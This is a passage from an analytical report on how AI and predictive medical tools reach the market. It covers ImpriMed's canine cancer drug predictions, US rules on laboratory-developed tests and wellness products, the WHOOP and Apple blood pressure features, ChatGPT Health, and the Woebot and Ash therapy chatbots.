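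At eight weeks the best model correctly identified 97% of the dogs that had reached remission and 64% of those that had not. The second figure is uncertain because the published percentages imply that only about 11 of the test dogs had not reached remission. At twelve weeks the model identified only half of the dogs that had not reached remission, and half of its predictions of failure were wrong.

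The study also could not show that predictions help dogs, because all the dogs had already been treated. The main evidence on whether they help comes from *Multimodal machine learning models identify chemotherapy drugs with prospective clinical efficacy* (Callegari, Tsang and colleagues, 2024), which followed 60 dogs whose B-cell lymphoma, the more common form, had returned after earlier chemotherapy. The dogs' vets, nearly all specialist oncologists, worked at 29 clinics in 14 states. Every vet received ImpriMed's report and could follow or ignore it.

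Callegari and colleagues gave each dog a matching score, the percentage of its later treatments that used drugs with a score above 0.5 in the report. They split the dogs at the median matching score, 87.5%, and compared the two halves with each other and with results from earlier studies. The column for all 60 dogs in the table below combines the published figures for the two halves.

| Outcome | High-matching half | Low-matching half | All 60 dogs | Earlier studies |
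|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer disappeared (complete response) | 53% | 13% | 33% | 27% |
| Cancer shrank or disappeared | 70% | 47% | 58% | 48% |
| Median length of complete response | 200 days | 48 days | – | 106 days |
| Median survival | 270 days | 83 days | – | about 110 days |

The differences in complete response and survival between the two halves are too large to be due to chance. The other two differences could be due to chance, partly because so few low-matching dogs had a complete response. The number of such dogs is five in the paper's text, but its percentage works out to four.

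In Pharmacy Times, Lim said that dogs that "received AI-predicted treatments" had a fourfold higher complete response rate and threefold longer survival. But the low-matching half included every dog that scored below 87.5%, so some of those dogs also received mostly recommended drugs.

The results for all 60 dogs are less impressive. Every vet in the study had the report, and a third of the dogs had a complete response, compared with 27% in earlier studies. With only 60 dogs, a gap that small could easily be chance. The low-matching dogs also did worse than dogs in the earlier studies, so the split may partly reflect how well the dogs were likely to do anyway.

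### Why a randomised trial would be stronger

A randomised trial assigns patients to a treatment or test by chance, so the groups should be alike in other ways. In this study, vets and owners decided how closely to follow the report. A dog too frail to tolerate the recommended drug might have received only a mild steroid, which would have lowered its matching score, and it would probably have died sooner anyway. Owners who could afford the recommended drug may also have paid for better care in general, or waited longer before choosing euthanasia, which the study counts as a death. After Callegari and colleagues adjusted for the cancer's grade and stage and for whether the dog was already ill from it, the high-matching dogs still died at about 28% of the rate of the others. The analysis did not adjust for what owners could afford or for how much chemotherapy each dog had already had.

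A good outcome can also raise the matching score. Suppose two dogs start on the same recommended drug. The first dog responds, so its vet continues the drug and every treatment matches the report. The second doesn't respond, so its vet tries drugs that scored lower in the report, and the dog's matching score falls. Both vets followed the report at first, but the first dog ends up in the high-matching half because it responded.

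Callegari and colleagues found and corrected a related bias. The formula that most human cancer studies use favours patients who receive many different drugs, and patients who live longer have time to try more of them. When the team shuffled the recommendations at random, the high-matching dogs still did better under that formula, so the team divided by the total number of treatments instead. This bias is a good reason to distrust similar studies that don't correct for it, but the correction doesn't solve the problem of the two dogs.

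Earlier studies are also a weak comparison group. Callegari and colleagues included only dogs that received at least three treatments after the report, which excluded some dogs that died quickly. They also had to estimate the earlier survival figure by subtracting the typical time to relapse from the typical total survival, averaged across 14 studies.

A randomised trial would be fairly easy to design. ImpriMed could test every dog's cells but send the report to only half of the oncologists, chosen at random, and then compare all the dogs in both groups. No dog would lose an established treatment, because none exists for lymphoma that has come back.

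ImpriMed sells the predictions that these studies assess, and its staff did most of the research. Nearly everyone who wrote the 2021 paper worked there. The 2024 paper lists only ImpriMed and a veterinary hospital in Kirkland, near Seattle, as affiliations, and Lim is an author of both papers. The company has since changed its models. ImpriMed's *Improved Single Drug Response Predictions Now Available* (2025) reports a 16% average improvement in accuracy, based on the company's internal tests.

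### From dogs back to people

Lymphoma is a better subject for this kind of comparison than a chest X-ray. Callegari and colleagues point out that diffuse large B-cell lymphoma is the most common lymphoma in both species. It usually responds to CHOP in both, and neither dogs nor people have a standard treatment after relapse. Results also come sooner in dogs. In the 2021 study, half of the dogs with B-cell lymphoma had relapsed or worsened within 235 days. Blotnick writes that ImpriMed learned more in five years with dogs than it could have in forty with people, because canine cells divide seven to eight times as fast. That may be true of dog lymphoma, but faster results from dogs don't show how well a model will work for people.

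ImpriMed could reuse its laboratory method, including the shipping liquid, which it had originally developed for human cells. Its staff had also learned to turn messy medical records into training data, which Lim told Pharmacy Times made the human models much quicker to build. The veterinary service also gave the company something to sell when it was nearly bankrupt.

ImpriMed needed new evidence for its human models. It obtained cells and outcome records from two hospitals in South Korea, Seoul St. Mary's Hospital and Asan Medical Center. It also had to test different drugs, 21 for acute myeloid leukaemia and 18 for non-Hodgkin lymphoma. An early lymphoma study covered 52 people. Lim called the results highly promising for standard single-drug treatments but said that combinations needed more work. The usual first treatment for the most common lymphoma is a combination.

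ImpriMed's software for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, seems to have come closest to approval, though it draws least on the company's work with dogs. It uses only clinical data, and no cells, to predict how newly diagnosed patients will do on particular treatments. Blotnick reports that Korean regulators have designated it an innovative medical device, but does not say that they have approved it for sale. Blotnick also writes that ImpriMed tested its models through the Mayo Clinic Platform, a programme that gave it access to records of about 3.5 million patients. Far fewer of those patients would have had the cancers in question.

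American approval has taken longer than Lim hoped. He told Pharmacy Times that ImpriMed hoped for FDA approval in 2025, but in summer 2026 Blotnick reported that the company's human predictions in the United States were still for research and investigational use only. On its undated page *Human Precision Medicine*, ImpriMed calls its human products prototypes and says it is seeking approval for the myeloma software in South Korea and the United States.

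Meanwhile, ImpriMed has found other customers. In December 2025 it described itself as a contract research organisation, which runs studies for drug developers, and announced that it would present human leukaemia data at a major conference (ImpriMed, 2025). A drug developer can send it an experimental compound and learn which patients' cells the compound kills and which of those patients are likely to do badly on standard treatment.

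Blotnick presents the animal record as the reason to trust this service, describing a model "checked against what happened to fifteen thousand" patients. The published evidence is much thinner. In 2024, ImpriMed said it had served a total of more than 7,500 dogs and cats, and its paper that year mentions training data from 842 dogs. More importantly, a drug developer needs to know whether the predictions hold for people. The American Society of Clinical Oncology advised doctors in 2004 and again in 2011 not to rely on this class of test, and only results from human patients can address that concern.

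For human medicine, the dog studies have so far been more useful as a test of ImpriMed's methods than of its predictions. They show that a company can ship living cancer cells across the country, test them within days and collect outcomes from dozens of clinics, which makes a human trial look more feasible. But nothing suggests that a regulator has used the dog results to judge a human product.

### Other companies with similar hopes

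The One Health Company, also in California, started out in Philadelphia in 2016 by helping drug companies recruit sick pets for studies that precede human trials, and then moved into cancer care for dogs, Scientific American reports. Its service, FidoCure, reads the DNA of a dog's tumour and recommends targeted drugs that doctors normally use for people. By January 2019 it had analysed tumours from about 60 dogs, all with paying owners, and the company had just raised $5 million.

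Its founder, Christina Lopes, hoped the genetic data would also help researchers develop human treatments, but at that stage most of the knowledge came from human medicine and was being applied to dogs. Lopes compared the test to existing ones for human tumours. Will Hendricks, a geneticist and paid consultant to the company, estimated that precision medicine for animals was five or six years behind precision medicine for people. Another American company, Innogenics, was also selling a genetic test for dogs with cancer.

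Like ImpriMed, these companies hoped to learn about human cancer from pets. But The One Health Company wanted to contribute data that others could use to develop drugs, whereas ImpriMed wanted to sell its own test for people. ImpriMed is therefore unusual, and its partial success is weak evidence of how often such a plan works.

### Tests that one laboratory makes and runs

Human medicine also has a lighter regulatory route for diagnostic tests. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses for patient care. For decades the FDA generally exercised enforcement discretion over such tests, so a laboratory could offer one without premarket review. The exception is narrow, and Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests* warns that a test outside the definition needs FDA clearance or approval before sale.

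Laboratories that use this route still have to follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). This federal law requires any laboratory that tests human samples for medical purposes to have a certificate, qualified staff and a quality-control programme. The laboratory must also establish the accuracy of each test it develops, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026).

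A test can be accurate in the laboratory and still be of little use to a doctor. ImpriMed's test would have analytical validity if the laboratory correctly measured how many leukaemia cells a drug kills, and clinical validity if that number predicted whether the patient gets better. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which represents laboratory professionals, has asked the government to require clinical validity explicitly, because the current rules do not.

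The FDA tried to close this gap in May 2024 by changing its definition of diagnostic products to cover them "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". This would have brought laboratory-developed tests under the same rules as other medical devices. Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The court found that the FDA had exceeded its authority, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB had itself opposed the rule, arguing that it could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and harm patient care. The FDA did not appeal and restored the old wording in September 2025.

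The agency's own figures suggest that patients may have lost more than laboratories gained. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) puts the benefits forgone at about $3.7 billion a year and the costs saved at about $1.4 billion. Both are central estimates from wide, overlapping ranges and leave out any effect on innovation.

The ruling also makes the lighter regulation more secure than it was under enforcement discretion, because the FDA cannot simply reclaim an authority that a court says it never had. The Association for Molecular Pathology now argues that CLIA alone governs these tests at the federal level.

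ImpriMed's leukaemia test looks like a candidate for this route, because the company runs its tests in its own laboratory. Blotnick reports that First Ascent Biomedical, which works in the same field, opened a CLIA-certified laboratory in Miami in February 2026. The myeloma software fits less well, because it analyses records instead of cells. Epstein Becker Green reports a general consensus that CLIA does not cover facilities that only analyse data, and ImpriMed calls the product "software as a medical device".

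This route also makes the difference between animal and human medicine smaller than it first appears. In 2018, ImpriMed lacked the cells and outcome records it needed for a human test. If it had obtained them and a CLIA certificate, it might have been able to offer the test even then without FDA review.

The government may revise the CLIA rules, which have changed little since 1992. In July 2026 two federal health agencies asked for comments on how laboratories validate their own tests, how they use AI to interpret results and whether data-only facilities should need certificates. The laboratory medicine association ADLM (2026) replied that AI tools should meet the same validation and monitoring standards as other laboratory testing. The physician Kaitlin Sundling expects the agencies to loosen the rules, and warns in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (2026) that this could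 lead to more misdiagnoses.

Even a stricter rule might require little evidence. The Association for Molecular Pathology would let a laboratory establish clinical validity with any of 13 kinds of evidence, from clinical trials to case histories. A non-randomised study as small as the one on 60 dogs could be enough to support a human test if it were done on people.

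## Wearables, health chatbots and the American wellness exemption

X-ray software for dogs does not need premarket review because its patients are animals. Whether wearables and health apps sold for wellness need review depends much more on how companies describe them.

### The two parts of the exemption

Congress wrote the first part of the exemption into the statute in 2016. Software is not a medical device if its maker intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease.

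The second part is enforcement discretion. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that it covers products outside the exclusion, including hardware. The FDA set out the current policy in *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6 to replace guidance from 2019. The agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the rules on premarket review, registration, labelling, manufacturing quality and reports of harm. It adds that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

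A product has to meet two conditions. Its maker must intend it only for general wellness, and it must present a low risk.

The simplest wellness claims concern fitness, sleep, stress or weight and don't mention disease. They need little scientific support; the FDA's examples include improving the flow of "qi" energy. A maker may also name a chronic disease if it says only that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and if experts generally accept the connection. An app can track sleep and exercise to help people live well with anxiety, but its maker cannot claim it treats an anxiety disorder. This distinction also matters for therapy chatbots.

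A product is not low-risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people unless specific controls are in place. These are mostly physical dangers. The FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate but does not consider this a safety risk as long as the manufacturer makes no claims about disease.

### When a body reading counts as wellness

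The main change in 2026 concerns wearables, which the policy now expressly includes, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). A product that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability (small changes in the time between heartbeats) can count as a wellness product if it uses a non-invasive sensor, such as one that shines light into the skin.

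The maker must intend the readings only for wellness and not as a substitute for an authorised device. The product must not prompt or guide any specific medical action. If it displays numbers like those a doctor would use, the maker must have validated them. The FDA gives manufacturer testing and peer-reviewed literature as examples of validation. It sets no minimum accuracy and does not ask the maker to submit or publish the results.

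The type of sensor alone can determine whether a device qualifies under the FDA's wellness policy. The FDA describes a glucose monitor sold to show users how their bodies respond to food, with a warning that people with diabetes should not use it. That is a wellness claim, but the monitor does not qualify because its tiny needles penetrate the skin. An optical sensor that also measured glucose could qualify, even if it were less accurate, provided the maker had validated its values.

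Several things take a product out of the exemption, whether they appear in its advertising, its labelling or the app itself:

- references to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds
- alerts that recommend a specific clinical action
- guidance on treatment
- claims of "medical grade" or clinical accuracy
- statements that the product screens for, diagnoses, monitors or manages a disease

A wellness product may still tell a user that seeing a health professional could be helpful when a reading falls outside the normal wellness range. But the message cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. This limits what the maker can tell the people who most need information. For example, a wristband can display a reading of 165 over 100, but not a message saying that this suggests high blood pressure.

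The text is also hard to apply. In one passage the FDA lets a maker say that exercise may reduce the risk of high blood pressure, but in another it excludes products that refer to specific diseases. The second passage probably applies only to sensor readings, but the FDA doesn't say so. Covington also found ambiguities that may make the policy difficult to put into practice.

On the same day, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals make decisions about a patient's care. Some of this software is not a device if the professional can understand the basis for its advice. The more it resembles a "black box", the greater the risk that the FDA will treat it as a device, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The exemption helps companies that sell to doctors, but not those that sell directly to patients. *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness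 and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, by the law firm Honigman, describes the two documents as more flexible in places but not wholesale revisions. However, the FDA reversed its position on blood pressure.

### WHOOP's blood pressure estimate

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a screenless wristband by subscription. In May 2025 it introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's systolic and diastolic pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The user first has to enter a reading from an ordinary cuff. The FDA objected within days, met with the company twice that month and sent a warning letter on July 14 (*WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, 2025).

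The first part of the wellness test is what the maker intends the product to do. WHOOP argued that the statutory exclusion applied because its feature showed members how blood pressure affects their performance and well-being. The FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It added that it had already cleared other monitors as medical devices even though their labels never mentioned diagnosis.

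The agency also found evidence in WHOOP's design and marketing. The app showed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range, and the website advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights". Some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA concluded that the company's disclaimers could not outweigh this evidence.

To pass the test, the product must also be low-risk, and the FDA said it was not. Someone with hypertension might get a falsely low estimate and feel reassured. If a doctor later measured high pressure, doctor and patient might both blame nerves at the appointment and delay treatment. Hypertension often has no symptoms to warn the patient before a stroke or heart attack.

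WHOOP refused to disable the feature (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025). Its kind of product had some political support. Weeks before the FDA's warning letter, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy had told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, naming WHOOP among them (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025).

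In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026), a consultant to medical technology companies, criticizes both the FDA and WHOOP. Karow argues that the FDA's theory would turn bathroom scales into medical devices, because weight is associated with diagnosing obesity, and objects that the agency relied on misuse by some customers without saying how common it was. But Karow also notes that WHOOP sold the feature only in its most expensive membership, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical, and needed a medical device, the cuff, to calibrate what it called a wellness feature.

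The comparison with scales does show that "inherently associated" was too broad a test. It doesn't answer the FDA's point about risk, because people can usually tell when they have gained a lot of weight but can't feel their blood pressure rise.

The January 2026 guidance then included an example very close to WHOOP's product, a wrist-worn device that tracks activity and recovery and reports blood pressure from an optical sensor. The FDA now says this device meets both conditions if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and doesn't imply a medical use. The FDA still tells makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type, a factor that had counted against WHOOP in July. It doesn't explain in the guidance why a falsely low reading has become less dangerous. Karow quotes the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying that companies can avoid regulation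 if their product is "simply providing information".

The agency closed the case on June 17, 2026, with a second letter, also titled *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). The letter cited the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling. According to MedTech Dive, these changes included new boundaries on the dial, so that users would not think the app was classifying their blood pressure clinically. A company spokesperson called the changes "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. Karow reports that WHOOP had also stopped using the phrase "medical-grade" for the feature.

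WHOOP had argued that its feature was not a device, but in the letter the FDA said only that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against this version. The agency could still change its mind or object to a later version.

By WHOOP's own account, the product's legal position changed while its function stayed the same, which is one sign of a loophole. But the relabelling may not have been enough without the policy change, since the FDA had earlier objected to any blood pressure estimate.

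### What Apple had to show

Apple took the other route with a feature that warns Apple Watch users of possible hypertension. It analyses signals from the watch's optical sensor over 30 days and notifies the user if it finds a pattern that suggests high blood pressure, but it never shows a blood pressure reading. Because the notification names a disease, Apple could not have used the wellness policy.

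The FDA received Apple's application in February 2025 and cleared the feature on September 11. Apple showed that the feature was substantially equivalent to hospital software that checks electrical recordings of the heart for a heart muscle disease. The two products check different signals for different diseases, so Apple needed its own clinical evidence.

The summary that the FDA (2025) published with its decision describes a trial of 2,229 adults with no previous diagnosis. Participants wore the watch for 30 days and also measured their blood pressure at home with a cleared cuff. Of these, 1,863 supplied enough data for the main analysis. The feature notified 41.2% of those with hypertension and 53.7% of those with more severe hypertension. It sent no notification to 92.3% of those without hypertension.

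A separate study examined six 30-day periods over two years. Specificity fell to 86.4% among the 187 people without hypertension, which suggests that false alerts accumulate the longer someone wears the watch. Most people who received a false alert got it in the first month.

| | WHOOP's estimate | Apple's notification |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A daily estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure | A warning of possible hypertension, with no reading |
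| US position | Enforcement discretion | 510(k) clearance |
| Evidence the FDA expects | Validated values, with no submission | Clinical results, software tests and tests with users, all submitted for review |
| Data used for development | More than 11,000 users and 32,000 nights of sleep | Sensor data from 86,000 participants, plus cuff readings from 9,800 |
| Accuracy the company discloses | No error figure in its description of the feature | 41.2% sensitivity, 92.3% specificity |
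| Duties after sale | None that the FDA intends to enforce | Registration, quality control and reports of harm |

Apple can retrain its model without a new application, but only within a plan that the FDA approved. It has to test that each new version is no worse than the original and tell users how it performs. WHOOP can change its algorithm without such a test. While the feature was in beta, the company said that updates might affect users' trends.

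Clearance did not require high accuracy. According to Japan's medical device regulator, the PMDA, Apple's goals for the trial were a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%. The feature could have met those goals while missing more than two-thirds of people with hypertension. The public benefited from the review mainly by getting a reliable account of how often the feature fails.

In a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, outside researchers combined Apple's error rates with national survey data to estimate what an alert means for different groups (University of Utah, *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure*, 2026). The table shows each group's probability of having hypertension.

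| Adults unaware of having hypertension | Before using the feature | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 36% | 75% | 26% |

An older person who receives an alert should get a proper blood pressure measurement, but without an alert the chance of hypertension is still about one in three. The researchers worry that people who get no alert will feel reassured and skip their usual check. WHOOP's description of its feature doesn't include enough information to make the same calculation.

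### How accurate the exempt readings are

WHOOP says it trained and validated its model by comparing its estimates with cuff measurements taken shortly after waking. It also said publicly that it stood by the feature's accuracy, "which the FDA has not questioned". This is weak support, because the dispute was about whether WHOOP had to submit its evidence for review.

Calibration makes a low average error hard to interpret. Most people's resting blood pressure changes little from one morning to the next, so a model could look accurate by repeating roughly the cuff reading the user entered. A more useful test would check whether the estimate follows a real change, such as a rise of 20 points over several months.

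In April 2025, an international panel of researchers wrote in *JAMA Cardiology* that cuffless blood pressure devices must be as accurate as the cuffs in clinics "or they should not be used at all", according to UW Medicine's *Caution advised toward 'cuffless devices' BP readings* (2025). The lead author, the cardiologist Eugene Yang, said that even some devices with FDA clearance or European approval lacked proper validation. The panel explained that cuffless devices gather data in such varied ways that one protocol can't readily test them all. The European Society of Hypertension has published protocols for them, but the FDA's wellness guidance doesn't require makers to use any particular one, so "validated" can mean quite different things at different companies.

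The evidence is better for simpler readings. Khushhal, Mohamed and Elsayed (2025), in *Accuracy of Apple Watch to Measure Cardiovascular Indices in Patients*, tested the watch on 260 people with heart disease, including 70 with an irregular rhythm. They compared its heart rate readings with those of a Polar monitor at rest, during exercise and afterwards, and found excellent agreement. For oxygen saturation after exercise, the watch's agreement with a separate oximeter was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The FDA lists pulse and oxygen readings during exercise among its examples of wellness uses, and these results suggest that an exempt reading can be accurate. They don't show whether blood pressure readings are accurate, because the sensor has to infer blood pressure much less directly.

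### Arguments for and against the exemption

Supporters of the exemption can argue that wearables provide information cheaply. The University of Utah reports that about 30 million Americans use an Apple Watch, and many people with hypertension don't know they have it. Even a rough estimate of their blood pressure could persuade some of them to see a doctor. Karow asks what harm there is in someone with hypertension wanting an idea of their blood pressure, since a worrying reading would probably lead to a proper test.

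The FDA also has limited staff. If it had to review every sleep score and stress graph, it would have less time for software that reads mammograms. A start-up may not be able to afford a trial like Apple's, so stricter rules could leave the market to a few large companies.

These arguments work well for step counts and sleep trends but less well for blood pressure, because Karow's defence applies only when the reading is worrying. The FDA's warning letter was mainly about people who get a normal reading when their pressure is high, and those people have no reason to take the next step. WHOOP's customers were already using its estimates to monitor hypertension, despite the company's disclaimer.

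The exemption also gives companies less reason to gather evidence. Apple and the blood pressure company Aktiia went through clearance, so they can make medical claims. A company that makes only "wellness" claims can now offer a daily blood pressure number without paying for clearance. Goodhart described this boundary problem in finance, but here the regulator moved the boundary.

WHOOP could still use its feature to test technology for a medical product. Its users' cuff readings help the company develop the algorithm, and its chief executive, Will Ahmed, has said it plans to bring more regulated medical technology to market. If WHOOP publishes its error rates or submits them to the FDA, its years of wellness sales will have produced evidence for judging a medical product. Apple has already done something similar by training its notification on data from a sensor in a consumer watch.

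### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, one day after the new guidance. It is a separate area of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records, Apple Health and other wellness apps. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI says the product can explain recent test results, help users prepare for appointments and answer questions such as "How's my cholesterol trending?" It also says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". More than 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

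OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians, who commented on the model's answers over 600,000 times. It evaluates the model with HealthBench, a test that grades answers against criteria written by doctors. This is more evidence than most of the veterinary vendors in Brundage's audit disclosed. But OpenAI created both the test and the product, and good test answers don't show what happens to patients who act on the model's advice.

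ChatGPT Health fits the American wellness exemption poorly. The statute requires exempt software to be "unrelated" to diagnosing or treating disease, but ChatGPT Health explains cholesterol results, which matter mostly because of heart disease, and medical records, which are full of diagnoses and clinical thresholds. The guidance on decision support doesn't help much, because the product advises patients rather than clinicians. OpenAI's strongest argument is probably that the product provides general information and that the company claims no medical purpose for it.

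A writer for Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center replies that a maker's stated intention is not enough to escape regulation, and that the FDA nevertheless leaves health chatbots unregulated. The FDA's treatment of WHOOP in July 2025 supports the first point, since the agency looked past a disclaimer to the product's design and its customers' behaviour. If it applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI would have difficulty defending its position. The FDA is still considering how to regulate generative AI in medical devices and has received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

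OpenAI was more cautious in Europe, where it excluded users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area at launch. Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI confirmed people in the UK and EU would have to wait until it had worked through additional compliance measures.

In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. A model that a company adapts or directs towards medical purposes probably is one. ChatGPT Health seems closer to the second description, despite its disclaimer. Ali Vaziri, a British lawyer, says in Lewis Silkin's *Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (2026) that regulators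 will look at what such a product does in practice.

Vaziri adds that if the chatbot is a medical device, it will count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and face further duties. That classification also depends on whether EU device law requires an outside body to assess the chatbot, as it does for X-ray software. None of this is a ruling that ChatGPT Health is a device in either place. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on healthcare AI, so the British rules may also change.

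| | Position of ChatGPT Health in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | On offer to early users, without FDA review |
| United Kingdom | Not available; probably a medical device on the MHRA's 2023 reasoning |
| European Union | Not available; high-risk under the AI Act if it is a device that needs outside assessment |

When ChatGPT Health was kept out of Britain, people there could still type their test results into ordinary ChatGPT, which the MHRA would probably not consider a device. A product with "Health" in its name and access to a patient's records may well invite more trust than a general chatbot, so there is good reason to examine it more closely. But OpenAI also stores health conversations in ChatGPT Health separately and does not use them to train its main models. British users who asked ordinary ChatGPT about their health did not get these extra privacy protections.

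## Woebot and Ash, two routes to market for a therapy chatbot

ChatGPT Health answers questions about any part of medicine, while some other chatbots only talk with people about their moods, worries and relationships, much as a therapist would. Two American companies took such chatbots to market by different routes. Woebot Health ran trials of its chatbot, Woebot, and sought FDA authorisation, but closed the app on June 30, 2025. Three weeks later Slingshot AI launched Ash, which it offers as a wellbeing app without FDA review.

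### Woebot's attempt at authorisation

Woebot first appeared on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). It led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Most of its replies were scripted, so a clinician could check in advance nearly everything it might tell a user. Nobody can check all of a generative model's replies beforehand, because it writes a new one each time.

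The company invested in research early. Its founder, Alison Darcy, was one of three authors of a 2017 randomised trial of Woebot in young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Darcy's slides in *National Academies AI and Neuroscience Workshop* list a second randomised trial, on substance use, with federal funding from 2019 to 2024. But most trials of chatbots from this generation were small, short or concerned only with feasibility, according to *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the main study of Ash.

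Woebot Health worked under both sets of rules. Its public app needed no prescription, and the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* notes that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the versions for adults, adolescents or new mothers. The company was also developing WB001, a treatment for postpartum depression. HLTH reports that WB001 received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2021. This designation gives a developer closer contact with reviewers, but the product still needs authorisation before sale.

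Darcy blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to Aguilar (2025) in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, a newsletter from the news site STAT. These were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI, and adding it made the problem worse because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on large language models. Darcy also complained more broadly that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it, according to the summary of STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025).

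This is the founder's own account, and it doesn't explain why Darcy chose to close a public app that had run for eight years without authorisation. Money was probably part of the reason. Bradley Karlin, of the federal health research agency ARPA-H, later told an FDA advisory committee that insurers and other payers favoured cleared prescription products and did not yet cover standalone conversational tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A company in Woebot's position had to pay for authorisation before knowing whether payers would cover its product.

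Another start-up, Kintsugi in California, spent seven years developing software to detect signs of depression and anxiety in speech. Its chief executive told the same FDA committee that long regulatory cycles and unclear reimbursement were difficult for start-ups. Kintsugi then failed to secure clearance, shut down and released its technology as open source, according to Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*. The two closures show investors that seeking FDA clearance is the riskier route, but they don't show that the FDA's standard is too high, since the evidence may have fallen short. Aguilar reports that Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new, and that this time it would avoid the FDA.

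### How Slingshot describes Ash

Slingshot AI, which had raised $93 million, launched Ash on July 22, 2025, after 18 months of development with 50,000 test users. Co-founder Neil Parikh told Tech Brew (2025) that he hoped Ash would widen access to support for people with problems such as depression, anxiety and social isolation. The company offered the free app to "anyone with a phone" in its press release, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025).

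According to Hull and colleagues, Slingshot built Ash by training a model on mental health material, including more than 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts, then refining it with clinicians' annotations. The material covers several kinds of therapy, including CBT. A classifier flags replies that might be harmful or off the subject, and a second language model decides whether to block each one.

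In November 2025 Slingshot described the product differently to the FDA. Its slides quoted the Ash website's statement that the app "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders" and does not replace professional help. They also showed that when a user asks whether Ash can act like a therapist, it answers "I'm not a therapist!" and offers help with "non-clinical challenges".

Slingshot AI used other examples to argue that Ash is safer than a general chatbot. In one, a user who has just lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The general chatbot expresses sympathy and gives the building's name and height, while Ash asks about thoughts of self-harm. In another, a user is tired but still chatting at 3am, and Ash suggests getting some rest. Slingshot picked these examples itself, so they show how it wants Ash to respond but not how reliably Ash does so.

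The change of wording matters because claims to treat a disorder fall outside the FDA's wellness policy. "Designed for therapy" would be hard to defend, much harder than "not a therapist". Slingshot has since withdrawn Ash from Britain but still offers it as a wellbeing app in the United States.

### What the Ash study found

Slingshot ran the study with researchers at New York University and the University of Washington, recruiting American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms between May and September 2025. To be included, users had to score at least 10 on a standard questionnaire for depression (the PHQ-9) or anxiety (the GAD-7), which suggests at least moderate symptoms, and complete at least one later assessment. Of 1,808 user records, 305 met all the conditions.

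| Average among 305 users | At the start | After 6 weeks | After 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score (0 to 27) | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Anxiety score (0 to 21) | 13.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| People the user could depend on | 1.84 | 2.17 | 2.18 |
| Times a week spent with someone from outside the home | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.05 |

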